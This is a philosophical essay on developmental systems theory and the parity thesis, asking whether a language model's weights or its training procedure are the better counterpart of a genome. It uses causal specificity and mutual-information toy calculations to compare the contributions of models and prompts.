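| Interactionism | Development needs both | True, but nobody disputes it |
| Causal indistinctness | They make the same contribution | False, and the theorists reject it |
| Millean parity | Both are causes, and there is only one basic kind of cause | Turns on a disputed view of causation |
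| Millean capriciousness | As above, and only practical interests lead people to single out genes | Implausible |
| No dichotomies | They don't divide into carriers of information that copy themselves and take control, and materials that do none of this | Partly supported |
| Informational parity | Any sound account on which genes carry information also covers some other factors | No account yet fits genes alone, though some let in very few others |
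| Distributive parity | Some non-genetic factor plays each role that a gene plays, and the reverse | The reverse is false, and the rest is doubtful |

The Millean versions are named after the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought it arbitrary to single out one of many causes and call the others mere conditions.

The copying of DNA shows why it is implausible that geneticists single out DNA as a cause arbitrarily. An enzyme called a polymerase joins the bases into a new strand. It can add any of the four bases, and the old strand determines which one comes next. Both are necessary, but only the old strand explains why the cell added this base and not another. Choosing the old strand as the cause therefore reflects more than the interests of geneticists.

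Griffiths and Gray agree that genes have a unique role as templates for proteins, but they object to treating genes as the source of an organism's form and everything else as matter that receives that form. Some philosophers accept this objection but still think genes have a special status because of their causal specificity, meaning how finely changes in a cause control which effect occurs.

### Kitcher's reply

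The philosopher Philip Kitcher replied in 2001 that ordinary interactionism already includes what is right in developmental systems theory. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez (2021), in *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, set out his principle of causal democracy, which holds that if several factors produce an effect, a researcher may legitimately study how the effect depends on any one of them while the others vary. The principle gives genes no special standing, and a norm of reaction is one way to apply it.

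Kitcher treats genetic determinism as the claim that many norms of reaction are flat or parallel, and he would refute it by measuring them case by case. He thinks it persists because people like simple explanations and complex science is hard to communicate. He feared that calling for a new biology would put off the scientists whose work could correct the mistake, and he complained that developmental systems theory offers nothing "that aspiring researchers can put to work".

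Griffiths answered that the research already existed. Developmental psychobiologists had spent decades changing genes and rearing conditions in the laboratory to see how behavior develops, and developmental systems theory was an attempt to state the ideas behind their work. The theorists also say that describing development as an interaction between genes and environment is too coarse. Dividing the causes into those two groups is only one way to sort them, and it leaves out the organism, which changes at every stage and changes its own surroundings. They add that Kitcher doesn't explain why experts who understand interaction still reason as if it didn't matter.

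Griffiths supports this last point with a survey that he and Karola Stotz carried out in 1999 among 81 Australian biologists with doctorates. The biologists had to choose one of five short definitions of a gene, including "a carrier of heritable information" and "a resource for development". Those with training in developmental biology were much less likely to choose the information definition than those from biochemistry and molecular genetics (reported strength of association 0.553, significance level 0.008). The biologists were also asked whether two DNA sequences were the same gene. Facts about the sequences' context affected the developmental biologists' answers but not those of molecular biologists without developmental experience.

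This result fits Oyama's diagnosis but supports it only weakly. Griffiths calls the result preliminary and says it can't show whether the information idea causes people to neglect context or whether both come from something else, such as training. The study also compares groups, so the molecular biologists who chose the information definition may not be the ones who ignored context.

Kitcher and the developmental systems theorists are closer on how to do research than their language suggests. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez argue that both sides too readily conclude that causes can't be compared when they are many and entangled. They describe the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner's study of research on the worm *C. elegans*, which found that researchers never think of genes as acting alone but still find them the most useful place to begin. Kitcher's plan to define determinism by the shape of a norm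 of reaction may also be harder than it sounds. *Defining Genetic Determinism* (2025) examines norms of reaction, "gene for a trait" and heritability, and concludes that these concepts mostly fail to capture a workable form of determinism.

### From genes to weights

Lehrman, Oyama and Griffiths wrote about organisms. Applying their arguments to a language model's weights is an inference, and it works better for some arguments than for others.

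Lehrman's objection to the deprivation experiment applies well to trained models. Suppose a developer runs a model without a system prompt to find out what it is like by itself. If the model is polite, the test shows that its politeness doesn't need a system prompt, but the politeness may still depend on the wording of the user's question or on the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Explaining the politeness by saying that training rewarded it repeats the phylogeny fallacy. The reward may explain why the weights have the values they have, but not how they produce a polite reply to this user or whether they would produce one for another.

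The argument about correlation applies equally to trained weights. Conversations with one model all run on the same weights, so the weights can't explain why one went differently from another. When a tester gives two models the same prompts, any systematic difference between their answers comes from the models. Whether a persona is in the weights or in the prompt therefore depends on what is being compared.

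The idea that genes carry instructions has a counterpart in AI. People often describe a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, as a way around the model's real character. This view is easier to justify than the genetic one, because the developers did intend the refusal. But whoever writes the system prompt also intends something, so intention doesn't set the weights apart from the prompt. Griffiths says the causal information in a genome is more or less its norm of reaction. By the same reasoning, the causal information in a set of weights is the whole function from contexts to probabilities, which includes the jailbroken answers as well as the refusals.

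In one respect, weights come closer to fixing a range than genes do. For a given software setup, the weights determine the probability of every next token in every context the model can accept. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to test, but the next-token probabilities are fixed for each of them. A genome's response to an environment, by contrast, also depends on the state of the egg and on much else that nobody has recorded.

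The theorists could answer that the qualification about software matters. If a developer connects the same weights to a tool that runs programs, the agent can do new things, even though the weights still give the same probabilities in each context. This resembles the mutation that can alter a body plan only once there is a many-celled body.

Parity holds in some of Stegmann's versions but not in others. Weights and prompts don't make the same contribution, since a model with random weights produces gibberish whatever the prompt, while a trained model writes fluently in response to almost anything. But this asymmetry doesn't hold between weights and everything else. Each model has its own tokenizer, the program that turns text into numbered tokens, and trained weights can also produce gibberish when run with another model's tokenizer.

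Distributive parity has to be checked separately for each role. A model can get a pirate persona from its context, through a prompt, or from its weights, through further training, but it can get a command of English only from its weights.

By Griffiths and Gray's definition, an instance inherits much more than weights. The tokenizer, system prompt, tools and any memory files also recur and help explain why one instance resembles the last. The idea of a life cycle fits less well. A chatbot conversation doesn't rebuild the conditions for the next one, which is done by a company's staff and machines. An agent that writes notes for its later sessions comes closer, but its weights resemble the scrub jay's territory more than the bird's genes. They are there whatever the agent does, and its success doesn't make more copies of them unless people decide to run more.

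These arguments are reasons not to call the weights a blueprint. The best evidence for a blueprint comes from persona vectors and from subsets of weights that bring out different personas. A developmental systems theorist would treat these as switches. Steering along the flattery vector produces flattery in the network and contexts where it has been tested, but more experiments are needed to show whether it does so elsewhere.

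They also count against treating the weights as the privileged bearer of a model's character. The genome view is open to this objection when it attributes a temperament to the weights alone, since a temperament shows only in some set of contexts. But the theory gives no reason to expect every trait to vary with context. If one model's refusal is canalized and another model complies under the same prompts, the difference in weights explains the difference in conduct, at least across the contexts tested. So the case against privileging the weights holds in general but can fail for a particular trait. Kitcher's advice to measure one norm of reaction at a time suits models well, since a tester can run the same weights thousands of times.

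The psychologist Zing Yang Kuo asked in 1922 how people acquire their instincts, a question people tend to stop asking once they call a behavior an instinct. Much of how a model acquired its leanings is on record. Training built the weights in small steps, each acting on the results of the steps before it. Lehrman described development in much the same way, so trained weights look more like something that has already developed than like what an organism starts with.

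## The view that the training procedure, not the weights, corresponds to the genome

Some critics compare the genome to a model's training procedure rather than its trained weights. An animal's genome exists before the animal has experienced anything. It helps build a brain, which experience then changes. A language model's weights get their values from training on text and rewards, so on this view they correspond to a brain that has already learned. The genome's counterpart is what exists before training: the architecture, starting weights, learning rule and objective.

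### A different place for the genotype

Both views fit into one notation. Let *T* stand for training, which turns a procedure and a body of data into weights:

weights = *T*(procedure, data)

probabilities for the next token = *F*(weights, context)

On the genome view, the second line corresponds to phenotype = *f*(genotype, environment), so the procedure is the genotype, the data are the environment, and the trained network is the phenotype. On the rival view, the first line corresponds to that equation.

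If the weights are the genome, two conversations with one model are twins. If the training procedure is the genome, twins are two training runs that use the same procedure on different data, such as French newspapers and computer code. Two conversations with a finished model are then more like one adult in two situations, although the model can be in both at once. The poison-control assistant and the pirate become two roles that one model plays, and it makes sense again to ask what the model is like apart from its roles. To measure the norm of reaction, a researcher would have to train the procedure many times on different data, which takes far more computation than changing a prompt.

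### What a genome has room for

The best argument for the rival view comes from the size of the genome. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behavior comes from wiring specified by the genome, not from clever learning, because animals can do so much soon after birth. Colts walk within hours, and spiders can hunt from birth. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species digs like its biological parents.

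But the genome can't specify that wiring connection by connection. Identifying which of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so listing all of the roughly 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters at 2 bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit, even without the strength of each connection. Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more.

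The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, few enough for its genome to determine each one. A mammal's brain has too many connections for this, so its genome has to contain rules for wiring instead. For example, the one-sentence rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors" can wire a grid of any size.

A training procedure is also a short set of rules that yields a large network. One of Zador's examples of a short rule with an interesting result is the training objective of finding the network that plays Go as well as possible. Another is the convolutional network, an architecture that looks for the same features everywhere in an image. He thinks evolution would give an animal this kind of constraint.

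On this view, a model's weights correspond to a brain rather than a genome. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla. Karpathy had just released a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small chatbot in the style of ChatGPT. The program relies on other software, so the whole procedure is longer, but it is still tiny compared with the networks that such procedures produce. Patel estimated that the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights stores about 0.07 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, or roughly a trillion bits in total. That is about 170 times what a human genome can hold. Patel summarized the view by saying that "the weights of the model are a brain", which isn't in the sperm or the egg and has to grow.

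Zador's evidence also counts against the view that the training procedure corresponds to the genome. A genome leads to a colt that can walk, but a training procedure specifies almost no behavior without data. The starting weights are an especially poor match for genes because nobody selected them for their effects. They are more like the chance events that make genetically identical animals differ.

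Zador therefore compares training a network from random weights to evolution and learning combined, not to an animal's learning alone. In animals, learning within one life is nested inside evolution over generations. The later paper *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* keeps this division and links the two processes through a compressed genome. Zador suggests that "supervised learning", the standard term for training on labeled examples, could as accurately (or inaccurately) be called "supervised evolution". His argument supports the rival view that a genome consists of rules, not connections, but it doesn't support that view's position on how much behavior is in place before learning starts.

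### A billion updates for each step of selection

A second argument compares the processes themselves. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* responds to a worry from AI safety. Evolution changed genomes slowly and produced human brains, whose learning then improved human abilities far faster than evolution had. Some people expect training to likewise produce something inside a model that improves its abilities far faster than the training does.

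Pope replies that AI developers don't train models in the way that produced this effect. In most species, what a generation learns is lost when it dies, and selection then shifts the mix of genes slightly. If a human brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates within a single step of evolution. AI developers train one large model and keep it, instead of deleting it after a billion steps of learning and then making one small change to the training procedure.

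Pope also objects to the idea that evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one. People alive today never lived in the ancestral environment. They are new copies of the same kind of learner, trained on different experience. On this view, people with similar genomes in different surroundings correspond to separate training runs, not to one trained model with different prompts. He thinks learning within a lifetime is a much more informative comparison for AI training than evolution is.

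AI development does have something like an outer process, since developers try out architectures and settings and keep what works. Pope argues that this process is small, and doubts that OpenAI spent as much computation on tuning the design of GPT-4 as on the final training run. Zador puts the number of lives behind an animal genome in the quadrillions. The rival view matches the genome to the right stage of AI development, but a procedure that people arrived at after a modest number of trials has had little chance to accumulate anything like a colt's ability to walk.

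Pope was writing about forecasts of sudden progress, not about what corresponds to a genome, and he advises leaving evolution out of such forecasts. His argument shows that weights and genes get their values in different ways, but it leaves open whether weights, once set, could play the role of genes.

### Where the training data belong

It isn't obvious what the training data correspond to in this analogy. The usual reason to call them environment is that a developer can change them while keeping the procedure fixed. This produces a different model, just as a different diet produces a different animal from the same genes.

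But the rival view defines the genome's counterpart as what exists before training, and that includes the whole collection of training text. An animal's future experience, by contrast, doesn't exist when the egg forms. Developers also choose the text, add examples of answers they want, and can reuse the collection for the next model. A collection reused in this way would count as inherited on Griffiths and Gray's broad definition.

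Pope describes culture as a way for one generation to provide better training data for the next. He estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in this way, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Patel suggested to Karpathy that models get this without extra effort, because a new model can train on the same text as an old one, or on the old one's output. Karpathy answered "Yes and no", saying that models had no culture of their own. For example, he said, no model writes a book for other models to read. On his account, models inherit their training text from people.

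People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether training text counts as inherited or as environment. If two models turn out alike because they trained on the same text, their likeness is a family resemblance on the first view, while on the second they are like unrelated children who grew up in one home. The choice affects whether the weights count as learned. If the text is part of what developers pass on, then almost everything that determines the weights is inherited, and the weights look more like an animal's innate wiring than like its memories. Anyone who compares the training procedure to the genome should therefore say whether the data count as part of the genome or as environment.

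### Between evolution and learning

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a middle position when he spoke to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026). He began by noting that models see trillions of words in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. No person sees nearly that many, so pretraining can't be much like human learning. Yet a trained model learns quickly from what is in its context.

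Amodei's explanation is that the stages of an AI fall between the stages of a human. Humans get many of their leanings from evolution, and a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. A language model starts from random weights. So pretraining has to supply some of what evolution gives people, as well as some of what they learn. He placed it, together with reinforcement learning (training on rewards), in "the middle space between human evolution and human on-the-spot learning". Learning in context comes between a person's long-term and short-term learning. In order from slowest to fastest, with the AI processes in italics, this gives:

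evolution → *pretraining and reinforcement learning* → long-term learning → *learning in context* → short-term learning → reaction

This explains why both mappings seem partly right. A single stage of training does part of what two biological processes do, so people who focus on one process will match the weights to the genome, and people who focus on the other will match them to the brain. But the explanation is loose, because Amodei places this stage on a line without saying what the line measures, and the processes differ in several ways, including how fast they work and what is left when they stop. He also said he didn't know the full answer to his puzzle.

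Karpathy had reached a similar position by different reasoning. He told Patel that he was wary of comparing models with animals, "because we're not doing training by evolution". Developers train models to imitate what people have put on the internet, and he calls the results ghosts or spirits. But he thinks this imitation serves a purpose like that of evolution, since it gives models a lot of built-in knowledge and ability that other kinds of training can build on. "That's why I call pre-training this crappy evolution," he said. In his essay on the subject, which MarketNews reposted, he presents pretraining as one possible solution to the problem of starting cold.

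Patel objected that evolution gives people "the algorithm to find the knowledge", while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy thought the objection was fair. He said that a model picks up facts in pretraining and also develops circuits that let it learn from its context, and that only the circuits resemble what evolution provides. He suspects that the facts get in the way, and he would like to remove some of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

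If Karpathy is right, the same weights contain something like a genome and something like memory, and neither mapping fits all of them. Nobody has yet separated the two cleanly, so the cognitive core remains a research goal and isn't yet evidence that part of the weights is a genome.

### Evolution as a kind of learning

Defenders of the genome view can reply that something learned may still be genome-like, because evolution is itself a kind of learning. Watson and Szathmáry make this claim in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). Learning theory explains how a series of small adjustments can store knowledge from past experience and use it to guide later behavior, and they argue that new results formally connect evolution to the same principles. If so, a genome also stores what worked in the past, and the objection that weights are learned is much weaker.

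One difficulty for this claim is that a good learner can handle new cases, while natural selection can only favor what helps now. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a simulation. Each simulated organism starts with a pattern of gene activity, which a network of interactions between its genes turns into an adult pattern. The organisms whose adult patterns are closest to a target leave the most offspring, and the target changes periodically.

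The researchers used a family of eight patterns, which they drew as insects made from the same parts. One, for instance, has antennae and both pairs of wings but no tail. The population evolved with only three of the eight as targets. The researchers then ran random starting patterns through the evolved network and counted which adults it produced. When the targets changed at a suitable rate, the network had memorized the three target insects. When the researchers added noise to the targets, or penalized organisms for strong or numerous interactions between genes, the network also tended to produce insects from the family that had never been targets.

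Engineers use the same two remedies, noise and a penalty on connections, to stop a neural network from memorizing its training examples. The remedies work in both settings, which is good evidence that the resemblance is more than a figure of speech. *How to fit in* extends the idea to norms of reaction. In its simulations, cells sometimes evolved the right response to a whole range of conditions after selection in only some of them.

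The simulation partly fits the view that the weights correspond to the genome. Selection sets the interactions between genes much as training sets weights, and the network of interactions turns a starting pattern into an adult as a model turns an input into an output. But the starting pattern is also genetic, and mutations alter it, so it isn't a good match for a prompt, which comes from outside.

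The formal result concerns networks that store and recall patterns, which are far simpler than a language model. A later paper, *Natural Induction*, also questions whether natural selection is responsible for this kind of learning. It argues that the learning comes from feedback between a network's behavior and gradual changes in its connections, and that physical systems can show it without reproduction. If so, an evolving gene network's learning may be due to the network rather than to selection.

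Even if evolution learns in the full sense, the reply only removes an objection. Weights and genomes would then both hold the results of learning, but so do brains, so this similarity is no reason to match weights to genomes rather than to brains.

### One score for a whole organism

The reply also doesn't remove a difference in how the two processes learn. A training step uses the error on each example to compute a separate correction for every weight, whereas selection acts only on whole organisms.

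A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to see the difference. Suppose it computes 3*a* + *b*, the right answer is 10, and the weights are now *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The output is 7. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 9, and its slopes are

slope for *a* = 2 × (7 − 10) × 3 = −18

slope for *b* = 2 × (7 − 10) × 1 = −6

With a step size of 0.05, *a* rises by 0.9 to 2.9 and *b* rises by 0.3 to 1.3, so the new output is 3 × 2.9 + 1.3 = 10. A smaller step would have brought the output closer to 10 without reaching it, but the one example would still have moved each weight in the right direction by its own amount.

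If *a* and *b* are genes, an organism might have a mutant offspring with *a* = 2.1 and *b* = 0.9, whose output is 7.2. This is nearer to 10 than its parent's 7, so the offspring tends to leave more descendants. The change in *b* made the output worse, but it spreads along with the change in *a* because the organism survives or dies as a whole. Sexual reproduction can separate the two changes later, and selection acts on many mutations at once in a large population. Still, a single organism's success or failure doesn't show which gene was responsible.

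For a language model the difference is very large, since each token of training text gives a correction for billions of weights. Karpathy's essay says models are pretrained on text because so many weights need a training signal that is rich in information. The difference probably also affects what is stored. Karpathy told Patel that a model's knowledge is a hazy recollection of the documents it trained on. A genome cannot record a single event in that way, because a gene spreads only through its effects on survival and reproduction, usually over many generations.

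The gap narrows in the later stages of training. Zador calls evolution a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. Karpathy described reinforcement learning on a math problem, where a model makes perhaps a hundred attempts and three reach the correct answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". Like the bad change in *b*, the wrong turns spread because the reward applies to the whole attempt.

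Even here, the software converts the reward into a separate slope for each weight, which selection never does. But this objection to the genome view weakens as more of a model's training consists of rewards for whole attempts.

### Weights that arrive ready-made

The other reply to the rival view is that an instance has its weights from the first token of every conversation, as an animal has its genes from conception. Karpathy made a related observation when he explained why models don't keep learning on the job, saying that with an empty context they are "always restarting from scratch where they were".

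Whether an AI learned its weights depends on when its lifetime begins, and Zador points out that "lifetime" and "experience" aren't well defined for an artificial network. An AI learned its weights if its lifetime begins with the first step of training, but received them if it begins with a conversation. The view that the weights correspond to the genome is about running agents, so its defenders can fairly choose the second starting point.

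Pope's account of animal generations fits instances of a model well. An instance starts, adapts to what is in its context, and ends, and what it learned is lost unless software has saved it. Saved memory files correspond to culture, the exception Pope makes for humans.

But the analogy doesn't hold for inheritance. In Pope's account, the success of some individuals changes the genes of the next generation. A successful instance doesn't pass on its weights with small variations, except in special arrangements such as those in *Self-Replicating Language Models*.

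The weights arrive ready-made, but so do the tokenizer and system prompt. Anyone who uses this fact to argue that the weights correspond to the genome has to explain why those aren't part of the genome too.

A more important problem with the reply is that animals and instances inherit different kinds of things. An animal inherits genes, from which its brain develops over weeks or years in conditions that affect the outcome, whereas an instance receives a finished network. A closer biological comparison would be an animal that began life with a copy of an adult's brain, including much of what the adult had learned, but no animal does. The rival view survives on this point because, although an instance may inherit its weights, they are the result of development that happened once, before any instance existed.

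The rival view has its own difficulty with ready-made weights, because it includes starting weights in the training procedure. Instead of starting from random numbers, many developers take a model that someone else has trained and train it further on a narrower task. The first model's weights are then the starting weights, so by the rival view's definition they belong to the counterpart of the genome. Zador discusses this practice, called transfer learning, and compares it with what animals pass on. Developers typically transfer all or most of a network's connections, whereas an animal passes on only what the genome can encode.

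## Whether genes and weights are causes of a special kind

Which part of an AI corresponds to a genome matters mainly if genes differ in kind from the other causes of an organism. If they don't, calling the weights a genome only means that a model's behavior depends on them, as it depends on many things. Developmental systems theorists deny that genes differ in this way, a position called the parity thesis, and several philosophers have tried to answer them by identifying such a difference. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), these philosophers usually take scientific explanations that everyone regards as good and look for what the causes in them have in common.

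### The cause that actually varies

In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) answers Mill's charge that it is arbitrary to single out one of many causes. He builds on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, in which, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Nearly everything in a cell passes this test for nearly every trait. Waters calls these factors potential difference makers. An actual difference maker is a factor that actually varies in some population and whose variation accounts for the variation in the effect.

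Waters's example is the eye color of laboratory fruit flies. Many things would have changed the color if they had varied, but in the experimental flies only one gene varied, and its versions accounted for all the differences in color. Waters takes this to be a fact about those flies that doesn't depend on what the geneticists were interested in. The same reasoning works inside a single bacterium, which makes many different RNA molecules (working copies of its genes) at any moment. The active genes differ from one another, but the bacterium has only one sort of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that builds the copies. So the genes, and not the enzyme, are the actual difference makers for the RNA sequences. In animals, plants and fungi, the genes aren't the only actual difference makers, because cells cut and rejoin the copies in ways that also vary.

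By this standard, the prompt is the actual difference maker across conversations with one model, while the weights are the actual difference maker across models given the same prompt. If the same model gives two different replies to the same prompt, the difference usually comes from the random sampling of tokens, though hardly anyone would say that this sampling explains the model's character.

An obvious objection is that somebody has to choose the population, and that choice reflects interests. Waters replies that interests only select the effect to explain, and that what causes it is then a matter of fact. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepts this once someone has fixed the population, but thinks that fixing the population also restricts which causes count. Lacking a certain protein might change a fly's eye color as surely as having a different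 version of the gene would. The protein is excluded only because every fly in the chosen population had it, so Waters has shown no general difference in kind between the two causes.

This objection is stronger for language models because they have no default population to compare. A company handling a complaint about its chatbot compares conversations, while a company choosing between suppliers compares models. Each company can get a definite answer from Waters's criterion, but neither gets a reason to rank weights above prompts in general.

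Stegmann raises a different problem, which is that biologists say a template determines its product even when nothing varies. In 1961, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added synthetic RNA made only of the base uracil to an extract of broken-up cells. The mixture produced protein chains made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. The templates were all alike and so were the products, yet the two researchers concluded that the RNA was acting as a template.

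The researchers had also tried other templates, which produced no chains, so one could reply that these trials supplied the missing variation. But they had also varied the amino acids, and only the tube with phenylalanine produced a chain. The amino acid was the actual difference maker in those trials, yet the researchers still counted them as evidence about the template. Stegmann concludes that determining a sequence must consist in something other than being the factor that varies.

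He compares DNA and RNA templates to the punched cards that early automatic looms used to weave patterns. Each step of the weaving depended on the next card and not on the step before it, and he thinks the templates control their products in the same way. A language model does something similar when a user asks it to repeat a document word for word, since each token it writes then depends mainly on the matching token in its context. In ordinary conversation the reply has no such template, and each token depends on all the earlier ones, including the model's own.

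Because the model uses the same weights for every token, they are more like the chemical rules by which bases pair than like punched cards. In copied DNA, adenine goes opposite thymine. Stegmann points out that if thymine paired with thymine instead, the copy would change, just as it would if the template changed. Molecular biologists nevertheless treat the pairing rules as background, because the rules stay the same from one base to the next while the template varies. By that standard, an explanation of why a model wrote one word and then another would cite the context and treat the weights as background.

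### How finely a cause controls its effect

A cause can also stand out because of how it relates to its effect. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward 2009) describes three properties of such relationships. The first is stability, which is whether the relationship still holds when background conditions change. The instruction "answer in French" has a stable effect because it works on nearly any capable model, unlike a jailbreak that works on one version of a model and fails on the next.

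Proportionality concerns how much detail belongs in the description of a cause and its effect. If a model refuses every request for a bomb recipe, then it refuses a given request because the request is for a bomb recipe, and the exact wording is irrelevant.

People who argue that genes are a special kind of cause most often appeal to causal specificity, a term that covers two ideas. The first is influence, an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, which is high when many different states of the cause lead to many different states of the effect. The second is how close a relationship comes to the ideal in which each cause has one effect and each effect has one cause. On an electric typewriter, the power switch controls whether any letter appears and the keys control which one, so the keys are the more specific cause of what is on the page.

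DNA resembles the keys. An experimenter could in principle get a cell to make any chain of amino acids of a given length by changing the DNA sequence, and there are 20¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹³⁰) possible chains of 100 amino acids. Interfering with RNA polymerase affects whether and how quickly the cell makes a protein, but doesn't change which protein it makes. Many environmental influences also act like the power switch. The temperature of an alligator's nest determines whether the embryo becomes male or female, but doesn't specify the details of either.

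Biologists describe this contrast by calling some causes instructive and others permissive. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott 2017) uses recent formal work on measuring causation to explore Woodward's suggestion that specificity can clarify the distinction. Calcott's typical case is a protein whose presence triggers the formation of a whole body part. Genes can be triggers too. Stegmann cites *eyeless*, a "master control gene" that sets off a cascade of around 2,500 other genes, all required for eye development. Conversely, the agents that cut and rejoin RNA help determine sequences, although they aren't genes. So specificity distinguishes causal roles more cleanly than it distinguishes genes from other causes.

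A language model's prompt can be a highly specific cause, since it has an astronomical number of possible states and changing a single word can change the whole reply. How specific it is depends on the request. "Write a poem" works much like a switch, because the weights and random sampling determine the subject, meter and images, but a request to repeat a document determines nearly every word of the output.

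The weights also have highly specific effects, because developers can train a model to give almost any answer to a given prompt. But a change to the weights can alter the reply to every prompt, while a change to the prompt alters only one conversation. An embryo typically gets the fine detail of its proteins from DNA, and the environment often merely permits development. A language model gets the fine detail of its replies from both its weights and its prompt, so the best argument for treating genes as special causes doesn't apply to weights.

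### Two models and four prompts

In 2015 Griffiths and colleagues proposed a way to put a number on specificity. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, reports that they used it to assess whether genetic causes are more specific than other cellular mechanisms, such as the cutting and rejoining of RNA. The measure is the mutual information between interventions on a cause *C* and its effect *E*:

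I(Ĉ; E) = Σ p(ĉ) Σ p(e | ĉ) × log₂ [ p(e | ĉ) / p(e) ]

The first sum runs over the settings of the cause and the second over the possible effects. The hat means that an investigator sets the cause rather than just observing it. The distinction matters because people choose their own models. If programmers prefer one model and poets another, the programmers' model will write more code in the records, possibly only because of who uses it. Assigning models and prompts at random removes the problem.

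The formula gives the uncertainty about the effect before anyone knows the setting, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterward. A toy case has two models, four prompts and four possible answers.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | answer 1 | answer 2 | answer 3 | answer 4 |
| Model B | answer 1 | answer 2 | answer 3 | answer 3 |

Suppose all the cases are equally likely. For model A, each answer has a probability of 1/4, so the uncertainty is log₂(4) = 2 bits. The prompt removes all of it and therefore carries 2 bits. For model B, answer 3 has a probability of 1/2 and answers 1 and 2 have 1/4 each, so the prompt carries

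(1/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/2 × 1) = 1.5 bits

If the investigator chooses the model at random while the prompt also varies, the four answers have overall probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.125, for a total of 1.91 bits of uncertainty. Learning which model it is leaves 2 bits of uncertainty if it is A and 1.5 if it is B, or 1.75 on average. The choice of model therefore carries only about 0.16 bits of information about the answer.

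If prompt 4 is held fixed, though, the model carries 1 bit, because A gives answer 4 and B gives answer 3. The prompt carries none, because it no longer varies. If any of the other three prompts is held fixed instead, the model carries none either.

These figures don't compare the two causes on quite equal terms, since the prompt's 2 and 1.5 bits are calculated with the model fixed, while the model's 0.16 bits are calculated with the prompt varying. With the prompt fixed, the model carries 0.25 bits on average across the four prompts. With the model varying, the prompt carries 1.66 bits. The prompt still carries much more. Together, model and prompt carry all 1.91 bits, but there is no single way to divide that total between them. Counting the prompt first gives 1.66 + 0.25, and counting the model first gives 0.16 + 1.75, so about 0.09 bits can be assigned to either cause.

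The ranking also depends on how common each prompt is. Suppose 97 percent of conversations use prompt 4 and each other prompt accounts for 1 percent. The model now carries 0.94 bits, while the prompt carries 0.24 for model A and 0.16 for model B, although the models have not changed. Stegmann mentions Weber's proposal to consider the differences a cause could make under biologically normal conditions, which would settle many such cases for cells. Normal conditions are less clear for a chatbot. A tester looking for dangerous behavior, for example, tries unusual prompts on purpose.

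A small number of bits can also matter a great deal. If prompt 4 asks for help making a weapon and answer 4 is a refusal, the 0.16 bits come entirely from the fact that model A refuses and model B doesn't, which may be the most important difference between them. The number of bits also depends on how the effect is described. If the only question is whether the model refuses, the prompt carries 0.81 bits for model A and none for model B, which never refuses. The shares of variation that researchers measure in real models also depend on their choice of models, prompts and outcomes.

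Mutual information leaves out part of what Woodward meant by specificity, according to *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019), which adds a second measure based on the variation of information:

variation = H(C) + H(E) − 2 × I(C; E)

Here H is the uncertainty about a variable, and the variation is zero when causes and effects match one to one. In the toy case it is 0 for model A's prompts and 0.5 for model B's, because two of model B's prompts share an answer. The variation also helps to identify triggers. Suppose a protein has eight equally likely levels, and the upper four all produce an eye while the lower four produce none. The mutual information is then 1 bit and the variation is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 bits. For eight gene sequences that lead to eight different proteins, the mutual information would be 3 bits and the variation 0.

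### Genes as inherited messages

Another approach classifies causes by their function, regardless of how much they control. Maynard Smith took this approach to the meaning of genes, but his proposal also covered other resources that selection has shaped. Shea (2011), in *Developmental Systems Theory Formulated as a Claim about Inherited Representations*, narrows the proposal by requiring a consumer, a system whose function is to respond to a range of signs with a range of outputs.

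*Inherited Representations are Read in Development* (Shea 2013) explains the idea with honeybees. A returning bee's dance correlates with the place where it found nectar. Other bees respond by flying a certain distance in a certain direction, which helps them only if nectar is there. The correlation helps explain why the dance and the response evolved. Together these facts give the dance a content, "nectar at that place", which can be false.

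For genes, the consumer is each organism's development, and a long period of natural selection produces the signs. Shea's main example is the ostrich, which hatches with calluses in two places where its skin will touch the ground. Calluses normally grow in response to friction, but the embryo has no way to detect where friction will occur. The probable explanation, from Waddington, is that selection favored a genotype that starts callus growth without friction. Shea concludes that this genotype both indicates that the skin will rub in those places and instructs development to grow calluses there. If the bird's anatomy changed so that other skin touched the ground, the indication would be false.

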